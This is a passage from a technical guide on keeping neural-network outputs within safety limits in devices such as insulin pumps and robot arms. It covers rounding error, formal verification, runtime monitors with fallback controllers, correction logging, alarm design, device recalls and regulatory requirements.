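Other common steps can undo a constraint. A smoothing filter mixes the new command with older ones, which obeyed older limits. If a robot's last command was 0.6 m/s and its limit has since fallen to 0.4 m/s, averaging the old command with a new one of 0.4 m/s gives 0.5 m/s, which is over the limit. Averaging the outputs of several models is safe if C(x) is convex, but the average of several paths around an obstacle may run through it. Many networks work with rescaled outputs, so the limits need the same rescaling. Developers should trace the output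 from the layer to the device and test the last value against the rules.

### Rounding, quantisation and new hardware

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round each result to the nearest available number. The gap between neighbouring numbers depends on the format:

| Format | Gap between numbers near 180 |
|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.00000000000003 |
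| 32-bit floating point | 0.000015 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.125 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips | 1 |
| 8-bit whole numbers spread evenly over 0 to 210 | 0.82 |

Quantisation converts a network to a coarser format to make it smaller and faster. In the 8-bit format above, a shoulder angle of exactly 180 degrees becomes 180.35 degrees, which breaks the limit.

A constraint layer's guarantee holds for any weights, so quantising the backbone may make predictions less accurate but cannot make them infeasible. Quantising the layer or its output can make them infeasible, so developers can run the backbone in 8 bits and keep the layer in 32 or 64.

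Some formulas stay within their limits even after rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the computed σ(b) is at most 1, the computed ESV = EDV × σ(b) is at most EDV. But the computed y = l + (u − l) × σ(a) can be slightly above u, because the computer rounds the difference and the sum separately. Replacing y with min(u, y) fixes this, because taking a minimum involves no rounding.

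For other formulas, developers can put a safety margin inside the limit. If they can prove that the errors in and after the layer total at most e, they can lower each upper limit by e. The 8-bit rounding error is at most half a gap, or 0.41 degrees, so a limit of 179.5 degrees in the layer keeps the final angle below 180. An equality leaves no room for a margin, so developers have to state a tolerance instead, such as requiring shares to add up to 1 to within 0.000001.

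The size of e can change with the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. With 64-bit numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. A margin large enough on the development computer may therefore be too small on the product's chip.

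### Proving a rule without a constraint layer

Formal verification can sometimes prove that an ordinary network obeys a rule. Developers give the trained network, the rule and a range of inputs to a program called a verifier. The verifier proves that the rule holds for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if every rule it reports as proven holds, and complete if it can prove every rule that holds.

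The simplest method calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step of the network. Many networks use the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Consider a tiny network with one input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The output y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose developers want to prove that y is never negative. The table shows the bounds for the whole range of x and for each half.

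| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The bounds for the whole range are too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent. They include −1, which would require x to be 0 in one term and 2 in the other. Splitting the range at x = 1 proves that y ≥ 0, because the bounds for each half exclude negative values.

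The split does not prove that y ≤ 1. Further splitting brings the upper bound closer to 1, but a piece of width w above x = 1 still has an upper bound of 1 + w. A verifier that keeps x as a symbol avoids this problem. Between 1 and 2, both ReLU inputs are zero or positive, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Leading verifiers do both, calculating bounds as linear formulas and splitting the problem where those bounds are too loose.

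The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for 5 inputs and over a million for 20. Verifiers can instead split on whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A proof is practical only if the verifier can use the bounds to settle most of these combinations in large groups.

### What current verifiers can handle

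Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the tasks.

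| Task | Adjustable values in the network | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Limits on power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
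| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The power-grid task directly tests output constraints. A network predicts settings for a grid, and the verifier must determine whether generator output, voltage or power-line flow can exceed its limit by more than a set tolerance. The aircraft task shows how much the tools have improved. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, while the original verification runs took up to several days and sometimes didn't finish.

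The difficulty of verification depends on the type of network and the range of inputs as well as the network's size. The winner solved every problem for the largest network in the table but not for the much smaller transformers. In the photo tasks, the verifier checks only limited changes to particular pictures, while in the safety-certificate task it covers every state of the machine within set bounds. A proof over the whole operating range is therefore a realistic goal for a robot controller with a few inputs, but not for a heart-ultrasound network, because nobody can describe all possible heart scans as ranges of pixel values.

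Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and a tool with a bug in its counterexample output made 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no such errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but made ten errors on other tasks. The designers of the transformer task had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, which are the ones that could have exposed a false proof.

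A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which developers can test by running the network on it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, developers can reduce the risk of accepting a false proof by using two independent verifiers.

Rounding can also make the right answer unclear. In an adaptive cruise control task with 50 problems, the winner claimed 34 proofs and two other tools each claimed 17 counterexamples. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to 51, at least one problem received both answers, yet no tool lost points. The competition rules allow this if the network's output on the claimed counterexample comes within 0.0001 of violating the constraint without violating it.

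### Verified networks that fail as deployed

Jia and Rinard searched for such borderline cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and used a verifier to prove that no small change to an image would alter its class. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove this, then had the verifier find the altered image that came closest to changing class. Finally, they randomly changed that image's pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by up to 0.0000002.

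Jia and Rinard repeated this for 64 images and five standard programs that run the same network on ordinary processors or graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed class although the verifier had ruled that out. A fast method with larger rounding errors failed for 32 of the 64 images, while the most reliable program failed for 8. Because they looked for borderline images, these failure rates are higher than a verified network would have in ordinary use.

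Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, by proving the claim for slightly larger changes than necessary, guarantees nothing unless someone has also proved a limit on the rounding error, which can be much larger in some networks. A verifier with looser bounds did not confirm the claim for any of the borderline digit images, although it did for 29 of the 32 originals. But they built a network that made this verifier give a wrong result.

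Sabotage can make the difference between the verified behavior and the product's behavior far larger. Szász and colleagues added neurons to a digit classifier that calculate 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, which switches the network between right and wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups on networks that gave wrong answers only in the format the verifier did not use, and all ten missed the switch.

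Another version gave different answers depending on the order in which numbers were added. With the same software on the same graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Every verifier detected this version, but six of the ten set-ups missed a subtler version that gave wrong answers in one of the eight environments tested.

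Developers who train their own network have little reason to expect a hidden switch, but a hospital that accepts an outside network because it comes with a proof has more reason to worry. If a trusted constraint layer follows the network, a switch can still cause wrong outputs, but only feasible ones.

A proof for the deployed program must match its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. Developers therefore need to fix the hardware, software versions and batch size, and repeat the proof when any of them changes. Quantisation can help if developers plan for it. Jia and Rinard propose restricting the network's numbers so that exact results are always multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine.

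### What clean tests support

Tests can cover the whole program, including rounding and the steps after the layer, but they can easily miss rare violations. If n independent tests find no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate p is about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

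A result of no violations in 3,000 tests supports a violation rate of at most about 0.1%. For a robot that receives ten commands a second, that rate would still allow 36 violations an hour. To support a rate of at most one in a million, developers need about 3 million tests without a violation. A single violation in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

The calculation requires independent tests. If 3,000 ultrasound images come from 30 patients, one unusual heart can affect a hundred images. Counting patients instead of images gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of patients with a violation. Developers also can't fix a fault, rerun the same tests and treat the result as independent evidence, because they have adapted the program to those tests.

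The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. A clean test on adults gives no bound for children, and a new scanner or robot needs its own tests.

Min and Azizan tested HardNet at 401 inputs in their function-learning task and found no violations. Even if those inputs had been independent random samples, the result would support only the claim that the violation rate is below about 0.75%. The stronger claim that HardNet never violates the constraints depends on the theorem.

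Developers can test a constraint layer separately from the network, at much lower cost. The layer has to work for any raw output, so they can test it on millions of artificial outputs without using a patient or a robot. The tests should include values exactly on a limit, very large numbers, and inputs that make the boundaries of two rules nearly parallel.

Tests should also include NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for calculations such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A program that rejects a dose only if it is above the cap will therefore let NaN through, while one that accepts a dose only if it is at or below the cap will stop it.

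### Construction, verification and testing

The table compares the evidence from a constraint layer or reparameterisation (proof by construction), a verifier and a set of clean tests.

| | Proof by construction | Formal verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Every output is feasible, whatever the weights | One trained network obeys the rule throughout a range of inputs | The violation rate is probably below 3/n |
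| Inputs covered | All that meet the assumptions | The range given to the verifier | Those like the test inputs |
| What can undermine it | A false assumption, rounding, a later step | A verifier bug, rounding, a later step | Related or unrepresentative tests |
| After retraining | Still holds | Needs a new proof | Needs new tests |
| After a change of hardware or number format | Needs a new bound on rounding error | Needs a new check of the deployed arithmetic | Needs new tests |

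Proof by construction is the best choice where a suitable layer exists, especially if developers plan to retrain the model often. Verification suits small controllers that are already trained or whose rules no layer can enforce. With either method, developers still need to test the complete program, because a proof about the network does not cover the pump's rounding or a mistake in the code. They should test the exact version they release, since a library update alone can change the order of a sum.

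## Checking and handling constraints in operation

Even when a model has passed every check before release, sensors will disconnect, calculations will finish late and untested inputs will arrive. Developers therefore need software around the model to handle these cases while the device is running.

### From sensor reading to action

In each cycle, the software should go through six steps:

1. Check the inputs.
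2. Run the backbone network to get the raw output.
3. Pass the raw output through the constraint layer.
4. Check the result with separate, simple code.
5. Carry out the result if it passes, or switch to a fallback.
6. Log what happened.

The table shows one cycle of an insulin pump and one of a robot arm. The pump allows at most 4 units of active insulin and delivers doses in steps of 0.05 units. The arm must keep its gripper 0.5 m from a person, and its speed limit in m/s is twice the remaining distance in metres.

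| Step | Insulin pump | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Glucose reading is recent and plausible; 3.2 units still active | Two sensors agree that the person is 0.8 m away |
| Raw output | 1.5 units | 0.9 m/s towards the person |
| Constrained output | 0.8 units | 0.6 m/s |
| Separate check | 64 + 16 ≤ 80, in steps of 0.05 units | 0.6 ≤ 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) |
| Action | Deliver the dose | Move |
| Log entry | Correction of 0.7 units | Correction of 0.3 m/s |

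The system should check its inputs first because a wrong input can change the limits. A reading should be recent, within its possible range, and consistent with earlier readings and other sensors. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes an aircraft component called the input manager, which makes such checks on data from uncertified sources before any safety component uses them.

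The separate check belongs after the last operation that can change the value, such as rounding to the pump's steps.

### An independent checker

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose developers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They run the fast program but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A simple check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program makes.

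Output constraints have the same advantage. HardNet++ took 500 steps to correct a planned path, but checking the finished path only requires evaluating its 80 rules once. The checking code is short, which makes it much easier to review or prove correct. Unlike the sorting check, this check shows only that the output is feasible.

A checker is useful only if it does not share the fault it is meant to catch. A second copy of the constraint layer may reveal a random hardware error, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong answer in both copies. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, describes this as the main concern about shared failures in digital controls at nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs, so ideally the checker should be written from the written rules by developers who did not build the constraint layer.

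The layer and the checker can also share a wrong input. If someone enters a patient's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, both will accept doses more than twice the correct maximum. A checker could catch this by comparing the weight with the one from the last visit, or by applying a fixed maximum dose that does not depend on weight.

The checker also has to keep running if the network's software crashes. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to run the network in one virtual machine and the safety functions in another. In the pendulum system, only the safety virtual machine could read the sensors and drive the motor, so it could block any command from the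 network.

### A simple controller that can take over

Nesti and colleagues based their system on the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Aircraft engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It does not have to do the same job as the high-performance controller.

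Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller optimises the flight over a wide range of conditions, while a second, simpler controller uses methods from the older Boeing 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the simpler one can keep it stable.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues estimated which combinations of angle and speed the simple controller could bring back to balance. They turned this into an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated range. The monitor disconnects the network when the index reaches 1 and reconnects it only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network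 drove it towards a fall, but the simple controller took over and restored its balance.

The monitor checked the pendulum's present state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues point out that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state. They left this check out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable range was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

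The controller also needed a new command every 4 ms, and the longest delay in 10,000 samples was 3.976 ms. If those samples were independent, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.03% of commands could still miss the deadline, or one every 13 seconds. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

Nagarajan and colleagues add that, for every situation in which the complex controller may operate, developers need a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is lacking, developers must provide it or forbid operation. For example, if a delivery robot's fallback is to brake, and its brakes cannot hold it on ramps steeper than 10 degrees, it must not use those ramps, even if the network handles them well. The monitor and fallback must also meet the certification level that the complex controller's task requires.

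Developers can combine Simplex with a constraint layer. The layer makes small corrections to the network's outputs, and the Simplex monitor takes control away from the network when those corrections are no longer enough.

### When there is no output to use

Software should check whether C(x) is empty before it applies the constraint layer, because some layers return a number even when C(x) is empty, as in the cruise-control example. If definitions or physical limits conflict, the software should reject the result instead of relaxing a rule. If norms conflict, it can drop the one with the lowest agreed priority.

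A moving machine may have no safe command left. The earlier robot, for example, was 0.3 m from an obstacle and needed 0.5 m to stop. Braking at its full 1 m/s² still lowers its speed at impact from 1 m/s to √(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 0.63 m/s, which removes 60% of its kinetic energy. If the software stopped sending commands instead, the robot might hit the obstacle at full speed.

When an iterative layer runs out of time, its latest result may be infeasible. Repeating the previous command is also risky, as the drone crashes with repeated proposals showed. Preparing a fallback before the calculation starts is better. A robot arm can store a braking movement with each approved movement, starting where the approved one ends. If the next result is late, the arm carries out the stored braking movement, which the software has already checked.

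If a sensor that sets a limit fails, its last reading becomes less reliable with time. Suppose a robot arm last measured a person 2 m away, and people nearby walk at up to 1.6 m/s. After half a second, the person could be 1.2 m away, so the arm should apply its rules using that distance. After 0.94 seconds, the person could be at the minimum distance of 0.5 m, so the arm must already have stopped. If the arm is also moving towards the person, it has less time.

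Glucose changes more slowly, so an insulin pump can wait longer for new data before falling back. After 20 minutes without glucose data, the Omnipod 5 automated insulin system delivers no more than the patient's preprogrammed basal insulin, a steady background dose, according to a summary by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. It returns to full automatic control when it receives a valid reading.

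A device that returns to automatic control can make a new error if it has no record of treatment given in the meantime. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment using a patient's own measurements, and recommends that they prompt the user to enter any such treatment. Suppose an insulin pump estimates that 3.2 units are active, but the patient has just injected another 3 units with a syringe. If the injection isn't entered, the pump can still deliver 0.8 units under a 4-unit cap on active insulin, even though the true total is already 6.2 units.

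### Clipping, abstaining, alerting and falling back

The software can respond to an unacceptable output in four ways:

| Response | Insulin pump | Robot arm | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the output to the limit | Deliver 0.8 units instead of 1.5 | Slow from 0.9 to 0.6 m/s | Small corrections with reliable inputs |
| Abstain | Skip one dose | Reject the command, then stop | A single output that makes no sense |
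| Alert a person | Ask the user to check their glucose | Ask an operator to inspect the arm after it stops | Problems that leave time to respond |
| Switch to a fallback | Deliver only basal insulin | Make a controlled stop and hold position | Failed sensors, empty feasible sets or repeated large corrections |

Clipping keeps the device working, but it can turn an absurd output into a harmful action. If a network outputs an insulin dose of 50 units and the layer clips it to 4, the pump delivers the largest dose the rules allow, even though an output of 50 suggests that the network or its inputs have failed. Developers should therefore set a maximum correction size and have the software reject any output that would need a larger correction.

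Abstaining can also do harm. Skipping one five-minute insulin dose has little effect, but many hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A robot arm that receives no new command may continue its last movement, so the software has to send a stop command. Even a stop may be unsafe if the arm has trapped someone against a table.

An alert works only if the person who receives it has time to act. A gripper moving at 0.6 m/s travels 60 cm if the operator takes one second to react. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers consider the user's reaction time and training when they design a fallback. The fallback should also not make it harder for the user to take over treatment safely.

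### Reading the correction log

Each log entry should contain the time, inputs, limits, raw output and final output. It should also identify the rule behind any correction and record any switch to a fallback.

Suppose a pump calculates a dose every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Corrections rise from 0.5% of outputs to 4%, or from about 10 a week to about 81, while violations stay at zero. A working constraint layer keeps violations at zero however bad the network is, so the zero is no reassurance about the network. Corrections often come in clusters, but a rise this large is unlikely to be chance if it lasts for several weeks. The inputs or the model have probably changed.

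To find out which, developers can run stored inputs from before the rise through the current software, then break the corrections down by rule and device.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The old inputs now also produce 4% corrections | An update changed the model or the rules |
| The old inputs still produce 0.5% corrections | The patients, surroundings or sensors have changed |
| One rule accounts for most new corrections | The measurement that sets its limit is wrong, or the model has changed in one respect |
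| A few devices account for most new corrections | Those devices have faulty sensors or unusual users |

An average over many devices can hide a serious problem. If 95 of 100 pumps stay at 0.5% and five rise to 70.5%, the average is only 4%.

A falling correction rate can also be a warning. If a wrongly entered weight raises a patient's dose cap, the system may stop correcting doses that are too high. A steady rate does not show that the model is still accurate either.

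No single rate of corrections is normal for all devices. The drone's layer changed about two fifths of the network's proposals in successful flights, so developers should compare each system with its own history. They should also check how long an output stays at its limit. FDA's guidance gives the example of a delivery rate that stays at its maximum for longer than expected without having the intended effect. For an insulin pump, this could mean that a blocked tube is keeping insulin from the patient, even though every dose the software requests is feasible.

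### Alarms and overrides

An alarm for every correction would quickly become useless. At a correction rate of 0.5%, a robot that receives ten commands a second would sound 180 alarms an hour. People who hear many alarms that require no action start to respond to them slowly or ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The software should log isolated small corrections and alert someone only when corrections are large or persistent.

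Hospital infusion pumps provide evidence on how people respond to limits. Many of these pumps contain a library of dose limits for different drugs. At a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. At a hard limit, it blocks the dose. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) tested this kind of decision support with heart-surgery patients in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps*. They found no measurable reduction in serious medication errors, and thought this was partly because staff did not use the pumps as intended. Nurses could bypass the drug library as well as override its warnings.

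The trial is evidence against relying on warnings alone, but not against hard limits, which work only if staff cannot easily avoid them. Hospitals can set both a soft and a hard limit for the same drug. Suppose the usual maximum is 10 mg per hour. A soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 50 would let a nurse give 12 mg per hour for a good reason, but would block a rate of 100 entered by missing the decimal point in 10.0. If staff override a soft limit in most cases and patients come to no harm, the limit is probably too strict, and staff learn from it to ignore other warnings.

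Some users should not be able to override a limit. Sha describes pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. The drug can be lethal, so the pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses the button.

An automatic device can also prevent a useful alarm. If a patient's blood pressure starts to fall, the device may keep it steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the blood-pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends showing staff how much treatment the device has given, with an alarm where necessary.

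### Insulin doses ten or a hundred times too large

In 2023, the maker of Omnipod 5 had to correct a fault in the Android app that patients use to enter insulin doses. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that the app ignored a decimal point entered as the first character. A user who entered ".2" could receive 2 units instead of 0.2, and one who entered ".20" could receive 20. FDA put the recall, which covered 28,919 devices, in its most serious class. The fault had led to two reported injuries and no reported deaths.

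The fault was in ordinary dose-entry code, not a learned model. A maximum dose of 10 units would have blocked the dose of 20 units but not the dose of 2, which can be normal. The app displayed the dose for confirmation, but this worked only if the user noticed the mistake. A better check would have used separate code to read the characters the user typed and compared the result with the app's dose. If that code had correctly read ".2" as 0.2, the app could have rejected the dose of 2.

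The iPhone app later had a similar fault. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so users who had changed their phone's regional settings could get 1 unit of insulin instead of 0.1. The app had about 80,000 active users.

In another recall, FDA says the iPhone app could duplicate a digit if the user pressed a number while using the phone's magnifier, turning 2 units into 22. Comparing the dose with the typed characters might miss this fault, because the extra digit could already be in the text the app receives. The app could instead compare the entry with the dose its calculator suggested and ask the user about any large difference.

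A constraint layer on the automatic insulin controller would not have caught any of these errors, because users entered the doses through a different part of the system. The final check therefore has to cover every dose the pump is about to deliver, whether it comes from a network or a person.

### What authorities require

In the US, automated insulin controllers have to meet the rules in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Manufacturers must demonstrate that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with a connected device, such as a glucose sensor or pump. The controller must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must record at least its commands and their confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The list does not include raw outputs, so a manufacturer that wants to calculate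 a correction rate has to record those as well. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) still applies these rules, in this case to an algorithm from Medtronic, a maker of insulin pumps.

FDA's 2023 guidance covers more kinds of device, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines, but it is not binding. It suggests limits on the amount delivered, how quickly that amount changes, and the total over time, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. For controllers that use machine learning, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training. It gives no specific advice on designing these controllers and recommends that manufacturers discuss the design with the agency.

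The international standards organisation ASTM wrote F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021), mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard sets requirements for the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function, and one of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot. Manufacturers can use it to meet safety requirements for a complex component that they cannot certify by traditional methods.

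The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as stopping, limiting speed and keeping a distance from people. An ordinary neural network would be hard to certify to such requirements, so manufacturers have good reason to put these functions in separate safety-rated controls.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but does not require output constraints. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk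 systems.
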